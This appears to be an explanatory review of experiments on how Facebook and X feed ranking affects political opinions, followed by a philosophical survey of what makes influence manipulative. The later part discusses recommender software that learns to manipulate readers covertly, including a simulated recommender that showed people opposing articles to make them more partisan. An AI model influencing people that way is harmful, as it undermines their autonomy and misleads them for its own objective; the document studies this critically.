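From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed and left the rest with the usual ranking. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), about 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. In a second trial with 23,000 Facebook users, the researchers removed reshares, which are other people's posts that a user passes on. They used Meta's records to measure what people saw and did, and surveys to measure what they thought.

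Both changes greatly altered what people saw. The chronological feed had a higher share of political posts, and on Facebook it also had less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends. Without reshares, people saw much less political news of every quality and clicked on partisan news less often. But neither trial detected a change in affective polarization, in how far apart people were on issues, or in their other main political attitudes.

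Removing reshares did make people worse at recognising which events had been in the news the previous week, by 0.07 standard deviations according to Cunningham's (2023) commentary on the trials. In an interview with Grossmann (2023), *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, Guess explained that most political news on Facebook reaches people through reshares, and that more of it comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Without reshares, people missed some false stories and a larger number of accurate ones.

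Guess suggested several reasons why attitudes stayed the same. Only about 14% of what people saw on Facebook was political, and they also got information from television, friends and colleagues. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and the effects may have cancelled each other out.

In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said that Meta paid for the study and would not consider ideas that needed new engineering. The researchers could therefore test only changes that Facebook could already make.

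### Emergency changes to the comparison feed

A trial measures the difference between two feeds, so changing either feed can alter the result. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its usual ranking around the time of the trial, meant to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, although they did say that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

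Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues later used another Meta dataset to count views of news links. From election day, 3 November, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%.

Untrustworthy content's share of the ranked feed was 41% lower than its share of the chronological feed, but the emergency changes could have affected about 50 of the trial's 90 days. If they cut the ranked feed's share by 24% on those days, a rough calculation suggests that the usual ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by about 32%.

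The real figure could be higher or lower. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues' data show a drop at the right time but not its cause, and a surge of election rumours in the same weeks could have hidden part of it.

The dispute matters less for the finding about attitudes. Participants answered the surveys about six weeks into the trial on average, around election day, so the emergency changes had little time to affect many of the answers. The changes could still have hidden an effect if they made the ranked feed calmer than usual, because the trial compared the chronological feed with the ranked one.

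Bagchi and colleagues also identify a more general problem. Platforms don't register changes to their ranking the way researchers register their plans before a trial, so a company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed just for the study. There is no evidence that Meta did this in 2020, when the election gave it another reason to change its feed.

### Turning the ranking on at X

X users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and asked which feed they had been using. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

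About three-quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one. The study therefore contained two experiments, one that turned ranking on for the chronological users and one that turned it off for the others. The table gives the results before any statistical adjustment. The first row is an average score out of 100, and the others are percentages of people.

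| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Negative towards President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |

Turning the ranking on raised agreement with Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 points, and raised the share of people who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points. Turning it off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

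Three of the four groups ended up with similar opinions, and only the people who stayed on the chronological feed differed. Chronological-feed users who switched to the ranked feed for seven weeks ended up with roughly the same opinions as its regular users. We would expect this if ranking changes people's opinions when they start using it and the change lasts.

The same pattern could also arise if the people who stayed on the chronological feed were already less conservative. This is less likely because their backgrounds and party loyalties were similar to those of people who switched. But the researchers asked about priorities, Trump and Ukraine only at the end, so they inferred the change by comparing groups rather than observing it in individuals.

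### Accounts that people kept following

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the lasting effect comes from the conservative accounts people found through the ranking and kept following. Posts from these accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so turning the ranking off doesn't remove them.

At the end of the trial, the researchers examined people's chronological feeds. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological one. The difference came especially from conservative activists' posts. The switch had no significant effect on whether people followed liberal accounts or news outlets.

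This would reconcile the two studies. Guess and colleagues' volunteers had used ranked feeds for years, and their new chronological feeds drew on the friends, pages and groups they had added in that time. Similarly, a driver who followed a campaigner against the road charge on the ranking's suggestion would still see that campaigner's posts in a chronological feed. Guess and colleagues' trial corresponds to turning the ranking off at X, which had no effect there either. It could not measure how the ranking had affected people when they first used it.

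The evidence for this explanation is thinner than the evidence for the change in opinions. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 people in the experiment that turned the ranking on, and the difference in how many followed a conservative account is about ten people. The researchers also didn't randomly assign which accounts people followed, so the new accounts may have changed people's opinions, or people may have followed them because their opinions had already changed.

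*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) helps with this last problem because it assigned accounts at random. During the 2024 campaign, it gave young American adults quiz incentives to follow particular video creators. Those who followed progressive-minded creators moved to the left on policy. Following new accounts can therefore change opinions, at least when people have a reason to pay attention.

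Differences between the two groups of users may also explain why only one of the two switches had an effect. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and more of them used X for hard news. The results hardly changed when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but people who change a default may also differ in ways that the surveys did not record.

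The ranked feed differed from the chronological one in its sources as well as its political slant. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% of the feed, but liberal posts were still almost twice as common. The largest political difference was in posts from news organisations, which fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The change in opinions came mainly from Republicans and independents, whose political content was 54.2% conservative with the ranking and 52.4% without it. That gap of less than two points seems small compared with the effect, so the drop in news posts may have mattered just as much.

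It is also unclear why the ranking favoured conservative activists. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, a study of Twitter before it became X, raises the possibility that such differences come from accounts' behaviour rather than their politics.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collected comments from four academics, who praised the study's quality but had reservations. The data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi thinks the ranking promoted whatever was most engaging, which happened to be conservative in the United States in 2023, so it might favour another side elsewhere. The philosopher Belén Laspra stressed that the shifts concerned particular issues and did not turn people into voters for another party. She also expected smaller effects among occasional X users.

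The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán noted that the study can't show how the ranking affects someone new to the platform. This matters because the proposed mechanism concerns first exposure. The people who switched to the ranked feed already used X regularly, and some may have used that feed before.

### Choosing what to ask

Feelings towards the parties did not change in either study. The results for opinions on issues differed, but the studies addressed different questions. A researcher studying the debate over the city's road charge could measure at least four things.

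| What is measured | A question about the road charge | Result in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What would it cost a daily commuter? | News knowledge fell on Facebook without reshares; the X trial did not test it |
| Position | Are you for or against it? | No detectable change on Facebook; views on Trump and Ukraine shifted on X |
| Priority | Is traffic a more urgent problem than housing? | Priorities shifted on X |
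| Feelings | How warm do you feel towards its supporters, from 0 to 100? | No detectable change in either |

A few weeks of different posts are unlikely to change a party loyalty that someone may have held for decades. Opinions about a recent investigation are easier to shift, because people have had less time to form them. Priorities are easier still to shift, because a person can come to think traffic is more urgent than housing without changing their mind about either. A trial that measures only party loyalty and feelings could miss most of a feed's effects.

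Researchers often combine several questions into one index, and the result depends on which questions they include. In a 2018 experiment, people paid to leave Facebook for a month scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on an index of political polarization. Cunningham points out that the largest part of this difference came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Leaving Facebook would naturally change what news people saw. Without that question, the effect was half as large and no longer statistically significant.

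A randomised trial can measure changes in opinion that participants don't notice. Researchers ask both groups what they think now, and the difference between the groups is the effect. AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study* criticises the 2020 trials for expecting people to report changes in their own opinions over three months. This would be a serious flaw if researchers had asked people whether Facebook had changed their minds, since few people could answer accurately.

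Self-reports are weaker evidence of behaviour than direct records because they depend on memory. Guess and colleagues had Meta's records of time spent on the platforms, but relied on participants to say whether they had voted. Gauthier and colleagues asked people whether they were using X less than before, and also checked the lists of followed accounts for participants who consented.

### Being given a feed and using it

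Some people in any trial ignore their instructions. In the X study, 85% of participants said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time. A browser extension recorded the settings of a smaller group of participants, 89% of whom were on the assigned feed.

Researchers can measure the effect of being assigned to a feed, regardless of what people did, or the effect of using it. Suppose 85% of each group uses its assigned feed and 15% uses the other one. The share of people using the ranked feed is then 85% in one group and 15% in the other, a difference of 70 percentage points. If the two groups' opinions differ by 4.7 points, the effect on the people who followed instructions is:

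effect of use = effect of assignment ÷ difference in use = 4.7 ÷ 0.70 = 6.7 points

This calculation assumes that being assigned to a feed changes opinions only by changing which feed people use. It is safer than comparing people who used the ranked feed with people who didn't, because people who don't use their assigned feed may be unusual. Gauthier and colleagues made both kinds of estimate and describe them as very similar. The effect of assignment is more useful to a platform that wants to know what would happen if it changed the default and some users changed it back.

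Dropout is a bigger problem. Of the 6,043 people who completed Gauthier and colleagues' first survey, about 18% did not complete the last one, and people who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out. If the ranked feed drove away liberals in particular, those who remained would be more conservative on average even if nobody had changed their mind.

Researchers can calculate limits, called Lee bounds, on how much unequal drop-out could have distorted the effect. Suppose two groups start with 100 people each, and 80 remain in one and 77 in the other. The researchers remove the three most conservative people from the larger group and compare the groups again. Then they put those three back, remove the three least conservative and repeat the comparison. These two results give the limits. Gauthier and colleagues concluded from this check that drop-out did not explain their results.

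Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, in *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*, describe a trial where the problem was much worse. Around the 2024 election, they had people use X for 28 days through an app that could hide posts from political leaders. About half dropped out, far more than the researchers had expected. The analysis includes only people who used the app at least once a week and answered the final survey. If hiding politicians' posts bored people who follow politics closely, they might have dropped out of that group but not the others, and the groups would no longer be comparable. The researchers also ran checks for this, but checks can rule out less when so many people are missing.

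### How small an effect a trial can detect

When a trial finds no significant effect, the true effect may still be too small for it to detect. If researchers divide N people into two equal groups, the smallest effect they have an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is roughly:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(4 ÷ N)

The smallest effect an experiment can reliably detect is 0.037 standard deviations with 23,000 people, and 0.16 with the 1,206 people in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment that turned the ranking on. Researchers can detect smaller effects if they know something about people's views beforehand. Guess and colleagues report a detection limit of 0.032 for affective polarization, and the margin of error on Gauthier and colleagues' combined measure of political opinions implies a limit of about 0.12.

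The effect Gauthier and colleagues found on that measure was also 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). When a study is only just large enough to detect an effect, its significant results tend to be overestimates, because an underestimate would not have been significant. The true effect of turning the ranking on may therefore be smaller than 0.12.

The experiment that turned the ranking off was larger, with 3,759 people. The estimated effect was 0.017 in the conservative direction, and the published figures imply a confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. If turning the ranking off had reversed the effect of turning it on, the estimate should have been near −0.12. The difference in size between the two effects is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

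Even very large trials can miss effects that matter. In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, Eckles (2023) gives the guesses he wrote down before seeing the results of the Facebook trials. He expected every effect on survey answers to be 0.02 standard deviations or smaller. The trials were too small to detect such effects reliably, so a null result would have given him little reason to change his mind.

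Cunningham compares the 0.03 standard deviations that the trials could rule out with the growth of affective polarization in the United States, about 1.1 standard deviations over forty years. The trials changed part of what each participant saw on one platform for about six weeks, and left their friends and family with their usual feeds. He estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such a trial would measure. That would turn an effect of 0.03 into 0.3 to 0.6, or between about a quarter and a half of the growth. He also writes that the results are consistent with social media having caused all of the growth, but that would require a multiplier of about 37.

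He doesn't believe that social media caused most of the rise in polarization. Polarization had been rising for twenty years before social media existed, and from 1996 to 2012 it rose fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. Other countries with just as much social media have not had the same increase. This evidence is more informative about the long-run trend than any of the trials can be.

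### Testing many outcomes

The more outcomes researchers test, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to show an effect by chance. By convention, a difference counts as significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the feed had no effect. Stray and colleagues tested ten outcomes. If the outcomes were unrelated and the feed affected none of them, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

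A strict remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Gauthier and colleagues' main analysis has seven combined measures, so the threshold would fall to about 0.7%. The results on policy priorities (1.6%) and the Trump investigations (2.6%) would no longer be significant, and the result on Ukraine would be roughly at the threshold. Gauthier and colleagues dealt with the problem by combining all the questions about policy and current news into one index, and the result for that index, at 0.4%, is below the stricter threshold. The study is therefore better evidence that the ranking moved opinions in a conservative direction than that it moved any particular opinion.

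Registering a study's plan in advance also helps. Jaidka and colleagues registered nine research questions, several with more than one measure. Their study's title mentions two results, on susceptibility to misinformation and the sharing of low-credibility content. Readers need the other results to judge how much weight those two deserve.

### Whether the change lasts

Neither study shows whether people kept their new opinions. Guess and colleagues measured attitudes while the feeds were still altered, and Gauthier and colleagues sent out their final survey while participants were still being paid to stay on the assigned feed. Gauthier and colleagues base their claim that the ranking has a lasting impact on the new accounts people followed and on finding no effect from turning the ranking off. To test directly whether the new opinions last, researchers could turn the ranking on for a few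 weeks, return people to their old feed, and survey them again months later.

The findings can also go out of date. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that knowledge from one-off field experiments "decays too rapidly" because platforms change so fast. Facebook's users now see a different mix of posts from the one Guess and colleagues studied, as the title of *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) shows. Meta also ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

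MediaPost's *X* (2026) reports that in July 2026 X fixed a fault that may have filled people's feeds with posts from accounts they didn't follow. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about the mechanism, a feed with fewer such posts should affect opinions less than the one they tested in 2023.

### Whether a changed opinion is a better-informed one

Suppose two readers of the city news site turn against the road charge. One had assumed it would cost £3 a day and has learned it would cost £8. The other has read a false post claiming it would cost £20. A survey that asks only whether people support the charge will record the same change for both.

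In the Facebook trial, removing reshares left people less informed without detectably changing their attitudes. In the X trial, turning on the ranked feed changed people's opinions, but the researchers did not test their knowledge. There is reason to suspect that people learned less, because the ranked feed had less than half the usual share of posts from news organisations, though some may have learned facts that the chronological feed had not shown them.

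The chronological feed on Facebook may also have reduced knowledge. Princeton SPIA reports no significant change, but Eckles found a drop of 0.035 standard deviations among the people who took part, with a confidence interval from 0.008 to 0.061. The results probably differ because the published ones give more weight to types of user who were rare among the volunteers. Weighting makes a sample more like the general population but makes the estimates less precise.

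Jaidka and colleagues tested knowledge more directly. They asked people whether recent events had happened, such as Mexico electing its first female president, and whether widely shared claims were true. People could answer "definitely" or "probably", but only a correct "definitely" counted. Someone who thought a false rumour was probably false therefore got the same score as someone who was certain it was true. If people were already leaning towards the right answers, a feed that only made them more confident could appear to make them better informed.

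Writing fair questions is also hard. One statement the researchers counted as true was that California had passed a law banning all sales of petrol cars by 2035. But the ban was a rule made by a state regulator, and it covered only new cars. A reader who knew this could reasonably have marked the statement false and lost the point.

People can hold accurate beliefs about individual events and still have an inaccurate overall picture. If a feed shows every burglary in a city but never mentions the weeks without one, readers may overestimate the danger even if every story is true. Researchers often can't check people's priorities against a correct answer, because no fact alone can establish that immigration is more urgent than housing. They can test whether people know the relevant facts about both issues, but people who know those facts may still disagree about which is more urgent.

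### What ranking does to the supply of posts

All of these trials change some people's feeds and leave everyone else's unchanged. But as *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out, social media users also create and distribute its content. If ranking changes what they write, the effect reaches both groups in a trial, and comparing the groups will not reveal it.

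Suppose that years of ranking by engagement have led campaigners on both sides of the road charge to write more contemptuously, which has made everyone 5 degrees colder towards their opponents. The ranking also puts the most contemptuous posts at the top, which makes people another degree colder. Researchers then move half the readers to a chronological feed. Those readers still see posts by the same campaigners, so they warm by only 1 degree. The trial correctly measures an effect of 1 degree, although the total effect of ranking is 6. Recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal the other 5 degrees.

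In a November 2026 commentary, Clementson calls ranking by engagement a "selection environment" for messages. A councillor might notice that an insult reached five times as many people as a careful explanation of the charge, and write more insults the following week. Other councillors would copy the tactic, and careful explanations would become rarer. Clementson argues that such ranking can therefore seriously harm the information people rely on, even if results on short-term persuasion are mixed.

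Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement*, built a mathematical model of a similar loop, in which people's behaviour affects the ranking, which then affects what they see and do next. In the model, giving more weight to likes and reshares increases misinformation. The model shows that this could happen, but not how strong the effect is on any real platform.

Guess agrees that his trials did not test this. He told Grossmann that effects on politicians and journalists deserve more attention and are more likely on Twitter, which relatively few Americans use but where both groups are heavily overrepresented. Politicians' and publishers' admissions that they have become more divisive are evidence that the incentive affects some writers, but they can't show how much of today's political writing would be different without it.

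Researchers would have to experiment on writers as well as readers to measure the effect. A platform could distribute some people's posts by engagement and other people's by a different rule, then compare what each group writes over the following months. But the writers would still read and copy one another, so the trial would probably underestimate the effect. Changing the ranking for a whole country or language would largely avoid this problem, but there are few countries or languages to compare, and an election or a war in one of them could affect what people write more than the ranking does.

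## What makes influence manipulative

Suppose the city news site's software learns that a reader clicks on frightening headlines about the road charge when it is late at night, and holds those headlines until then. If the reader turns against the charge, most people would call the late-night headlines manipulative, but they would not call a good argument manipulative if it had the same effect. Philosophers disagree about what explains the difference.

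### Persuasion, coercion and nudging

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) starts from the idea that you can influence a decision by changing either a person's options or how the person understands them. Persuasion does either openly. In the paper's example, the manager of a car dealership wants her staff to work late. She can persuade them by arguing that late shifts bring in more commission or by offering overtime pay, and they can still say no. She coerces them if she threatens to sack anyone who refuses and they can't afford to lose their jobs, because that leaves them only one acceptable option. Even then, the staff understand what is happening and decide for themselves to give in. A manipulator interferes with how people decide, so those who discover it feel "played" rather than used.

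News recommenders rarely coerce anyone, because readers can usually look elsewhere. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions one possible exception, in which a person relies on a single search engine that hides results to suit its own objective.

A nudge makes some choices more likely without removing any, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. Ranking is a nudge in this sense, because readers are much more likely to open the top item. Defenders of nudges argue that choosing what goes at eye level can't be manipulative, because something has to go there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by the philosopher Robert Noggle in March 2026) answers with the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a job candidate to bump a rival out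 of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a news site has to put something first, but that doesn't excuse every reason for choosing a particular story.

The canteen also treats everyone alike. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls nudges that software adapts to each person "hypernudges". These worry Susser and colleagues because the more a company knows about someone's weak points, the better it can target them. A personalised feed makes such targeting possible, even if its owner never does it.

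People usually use "manipulation" as a criticism, but few philosophers think it is always wrong. An interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing a bomb's location has probably done the right thing. A common view is that there is a presumption against manipulation, but stronger reasons can outweigh it, and it doesn't apply at all in some settings, such as a football match, where players feint.

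### Influence that people don't notice

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. They illustrate this with a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. Friends who openly parade the finest martinis in front of this person are tempting them, not manipulating them. Other friends, who know that the person worries about their weight, hear that the person plans an evening of drinking. They quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them, and the person stays sober. The articles are accurate and the decision is a good one, but the friends have manipulated the person, because the person doesn't know that anyone arranged the reading.

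Influence can be hidden even when people see the message. Smokers can guess why cigarette packets carry gruesome pictures. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to put them there, to turn smokers into drinkers, smokers would be wrong about the pictures' purpose, which they could normally take for granted. Susser and colleagues apply the same reasoning to advertisements that imitate articles, which work because readers judge them as news.

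Strictly, being hidden is the only essential condition for manipulation in this account. Exploiting a weakness is the usual way to influence people without their noticing, and targeting an individual's weaknesses makes the manipulation worse. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by the same authors, includes exploiting weaknesses in the definition itself. Their clearest example is a leaked 2017 Facebook document that reportedly described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt worthless or insecure. Facebook denied offering such targeting.

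On this account, manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices. Autonomous people can think a decision through and endorse the reasons behind it. They can be influenced and needn't reflect constantly, but if asked why they did something, they must be able to give a roughly correct answer that they accept. The sober martini lover can't, because their answer would leave out the friends' influence.

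Klenk (2021) replies in *(Online) manipulation* that plenty of manipulation is visible. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice plans a trip to New York and her father, Mike, keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk's own example is Marianne, a moderate Republican who uses Twitter. She believes its algorithm favours posts that stir people up, and she knows the radicals she follows want to provoke her. She still resents the media and the left more after each visit.

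Susser and colleagues can answer that Janice's father coerced her if she could not resist, and persuaded her with a bad reason if she could. This is plausible for Janice but less so for Marianne, because nobody has taken away any of Marianne's options and she doesn't think the posts have given her a reason for her resentment. Ashton and Franklin also hold that manipulation can be open, and put more weight on whether the person has given permission.

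Klenk adds that if manipulation has to be hidden, it ends when the victim notices. A platform could then present manipulation as a public education problem and leave its feed unchanged. Susser and colleagues largely avoid this by focusing on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people. A practice can be manipulative even if some readers notice it.

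### Influence that gets around reason

Another long-standing idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The best case for it is an imaginary subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without considering whether they want it. The advertisement undermines their autonomy, in the sense of governing themselves by reasoning.

Real influence almost never bypasses reasoning completely. Janice thinks about her trip, and Marianne thinks about the posts she reads. A definition of manipulation that required a complete bypass would therefore exclude both guilt trips and provocative feeds. Widening it to cover any influence that isn't rational would include too much. A photograph of a child hit by a car may move a reader to support the road charge without adding any new fact, and it isn't obviously manipulative. Nor is dressing smartly for an interview, although a good suit is poor evidence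 of what somebody is like at work. If emotional appeals can be rational, we still need a way to tell the acceptable ones from the rest, which the definition was supposed to provide.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo proposed a subtler version in 2025, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses. In Renzo's view, a manipulator exploits the target's reasoning rather than switching it off, deliberately causing the target to respond badly to the reasons they have. This describes misleading news pages well, since they depend on readers drawing conclusions from them. But it is hard to say which reasons count. A headline that makes a commuter angry about an £8 charge may help them respond to their financial reasons while distracting them from their reasons to want clean air.

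### Influence that leads people into error

Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. On his account, beliefs ought to be true, attention ought to go to what matters for the decision, and emotions ought to suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone depart from one of these standards. Shakespeare's Iago leads Othello to believe falsehoods, focus too much on a handkerchief and feel unwarranted jealousy. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account and credits it with explaining many standard cases, but rejects it.

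This account is especially useful for news because it covers manipulation by true statements. Suppose an editor who wants the road charge to fail leads every day with a true story about a driver who can't afford it. Together, the stories make hardship seem far more common than the editor knows it to be.

Philosophers who take this approach disagree about how to judge what counts as an error. In 1996, Noggle judged it by the influencer's own beliefs, so Mike doesn't manipulate Janice if he sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty, as he does. Others use an objective standard, by which Mike manipulates Janice if her guilt is excessive. The choice matters for partisan media, because a columnist who sincerely believes that the council is plotting against drivers is not manipulating anyone by Noggle's 1996 standard, however far-fetched the columns are.

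The martini lover's secretive friends are a problem for both versions, because they leave the martini lover better informed and with no inappropriate feelings. Nagging is also a problem, since a teenager who begs for a phone until a parent gives in hasn't misled the parent about anything. In 2025 Noggle offered a wider account, in which manipulation works by inducing mistakes, including giving in against one's better judgement. A news app that keeps sending alerts to someone who has resolved to stop checking it would count as manipulative on this account. Noggle writes in the encyclopedia that it remains to be seen whether others will accept this explanation of pressure.

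The link between manipulation and autonomy is also weaker here. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation doesn't take away people's autonomy, because the victim still makes a choice. One reply is that people also need to be able to pursue their own aims. A feed might lead a commuter to believe that the road charge costs £20 a day instead of £8. If the commuter then votes against it to save money, they have reasoned competently from their own values but may still end up with something they didn't want.

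### Influence that doesn't care about reasons

Klenk's own account is that manipulation is careless influence. A person acts manipulatively if two conditions hold:

- they use some method to get someone to do, think or feel something
- they disregard whether that method shows the other person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

One test for manipulation is whether the influencer would have picked the same method even if it had shown the other person no reasons. Suppose the city site sends an alert about a council vote. The alert isn't manipulative if the site chose the wording because it tells readers why the vote affects them, but it is if the site would have sent whatever got the most taps, even if the wording happens to be informative.

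This account fits engagement ranking better than the others do, because it allows influence to be manipulative even when nobody wants readers to be misled. It also explains what is wrong in Marianne's case, where the people who provoke her would use any post that worked. Autonomy here is the ability to act on one's reasons, which careless influence does nothing to support.

An obvious objection to Klenk's account is that it makes too much influence manipulative. Parents often get small children into their coats by whatever means work, and few shops care whether a display helps customers see their reasons for buying. Klenk accepts that such cases are manipulative and concludes that manipulation isn't wrong by definition. That is consistent, but then showing that a feed is manipulative doesn't count against it without further argument. The account also excludes some cases that other accounts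 include. The secretive friends weren't careless, because they chose their articles for the good reasons in them. And Klenk counts Mike as a manipulator even though Mike tells Janice what he takes to be her reason for staying at home.

### Whether software can manipulate without intending to

A recommender can test headlines, layouts and alerts and keep whatever raises engagement, and the result may be something we would call manipulative if an editor had chosen it. Susser and colleagues think manipulation requires an intention to hide the influence, so they would not call this result manipulation unless somebody meant it to happen. Others say that software manipulates in a looser sense, or blame designers for not taking enough care. The philosopher Marcia Baron's view of human manipulators supports blaming the designers. She thinks it is enough to aim at getting someone to do what you want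 while being reckless about how, which could describe a company that sets its software to maximise clicks and never checks what it has learned to do.

In 2021, Klenk suggested that machines may only be able to influence people carelessly, because most could not grasp what a reason is. This is outdated as a general claim, since language models can now set out the reasons for and against a road charge. It still seems right about a ranking model that only predicts who will reply.

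Carroll and colleagues break the problem into four parts that researchers might measure separately.

The first is an incentive to influence people, which a recommender that maximises clicks over many visits can have. But the recommender may never find a way to get more clicks by influencing people, and one without this incentive could still do something manipulative by accident.

Intent, in their sense, does not require consciousness. Software intends an effect if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve its objective. One definition they discuss requires that the software had alternatives, can observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefits from it. A model that only scores the chance of an immediate reply does not predict any change in the reader. Software trained on months of behaviour is harder to classify, because it may have learned that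 a sequence of articles serves its objective without containing any forecast that a researcher could inspect. One could instead test whether it would change its strategy if its actions had different effects. By this test, the simulated recommender that showed people opposing articles to make them more partisan probably intended that effect, since the strategy would have brought it no reward if people had not reacted that way.

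Covertness is how unaware people are of the ways the software is trying to change them. Asking them is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system and tend to say yes to such questions. With complex models, even the designers may not know. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that influence people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. Marianne's case is a problem for this view too, because she knows about the influence and doesn't agree to it, yet nobody has forced her to do anything.

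Harm is the hardest criterion to settle. One proposal is that an action harms people if they would have been better off without it, but this requires a judgement about the baseline, as do penalties on preference shifts. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid that judgement, but software that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn more would then count as manipulative.

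Carroll and colleagues don't combine the four parts into a definition. If intent isn't required, a single unlucky experiment by the software could count as manipulation, but researchers haven't yet agreed on how to detect intent. They conclude that researchers can't rule out unintended manipulation by existing systems and that precautions are probably justified. Their evidence about real recommenders is suggestive at most. Platforms have had to push down clickbait and angry posts, as one would expect if either the software or writers had learned to exploit readers' reactions.

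### Asking what is wrong instead of what to call it

Some philosophers doubt that "manipulation" can be defined. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that cases of manipulation merely resemble one another, in that the influencer operates the other person like a mechanism. He also argued that most manipulation is harmless, such as putting a shy guest at ease. Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it violates some other right. Barnhill suggests that in practice we should identify what bothers people about an influence and ask whether it is a problem.

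Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, provide a checklist for doing this. The name stands for five groups of reasons why influence may be wrong:

- Secrecy: the person isn't fully aware of the intention behind the influence, or of the means.
- Harm: the influence causes harm.
- Agency: it removes options, attaches costs or rewards to them, happens without consent, bypasses reason, or can't be resisted.
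- Privacy: it uses personal information in a way the person had not agreed to, or relies on mass surveillance.
- Exogeneity: it puts other people's interests ahead of the person's own, or gives one group power over another.

A news site could go through this list without first deciding whether its feed is manipulative. The late-night headlines would raise concerns about secrecy, privacy and whose interests they serve, which the site could address respectively by explaining the ranking, no longer using the time of day, or changing the objective. But the list has no weights or threshold. Paying a salary has one of the listed properties, since it attaches a reward to an option, and nearly every personalised feed has at least one. The list is therefore better for finding problems than for deciding which feeds are unacceptable.

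Intention is not on the list, but Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues say separately that it can affect how serious a wrong is, as in the difference between murder and manslaughter. They report that most machine ethicists and policymakers hold the people who design or deploy a system responsible for what it does. On that view, the puzzle about software's intentions matters less than it seems.

All of this concerns what an influencer does to a particular person. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2022) conclude that the main problem is instead a crisis of legitimacy. They examine objections to AI that uses people's data to shape their behaviour, including the objection that it manipulates them, and find each more convincing as a complaint about the structure of society than about individual dealings. A feed might shift each reader's view of the road charge too little to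 give anyone a strong personal grievance, yet still decide a close vote. Everyone could then ask what entitles the feed's owner to that much power.

*The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues) argues that current recommenders concentrate power and weaken users' control, and proposes that language-model agents choose content for people instead. An agent that really worked for the reader would remove much of the conflict of interest, but it could still influence the reader without the reader noticing.

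### Facebook's experiment on emotions

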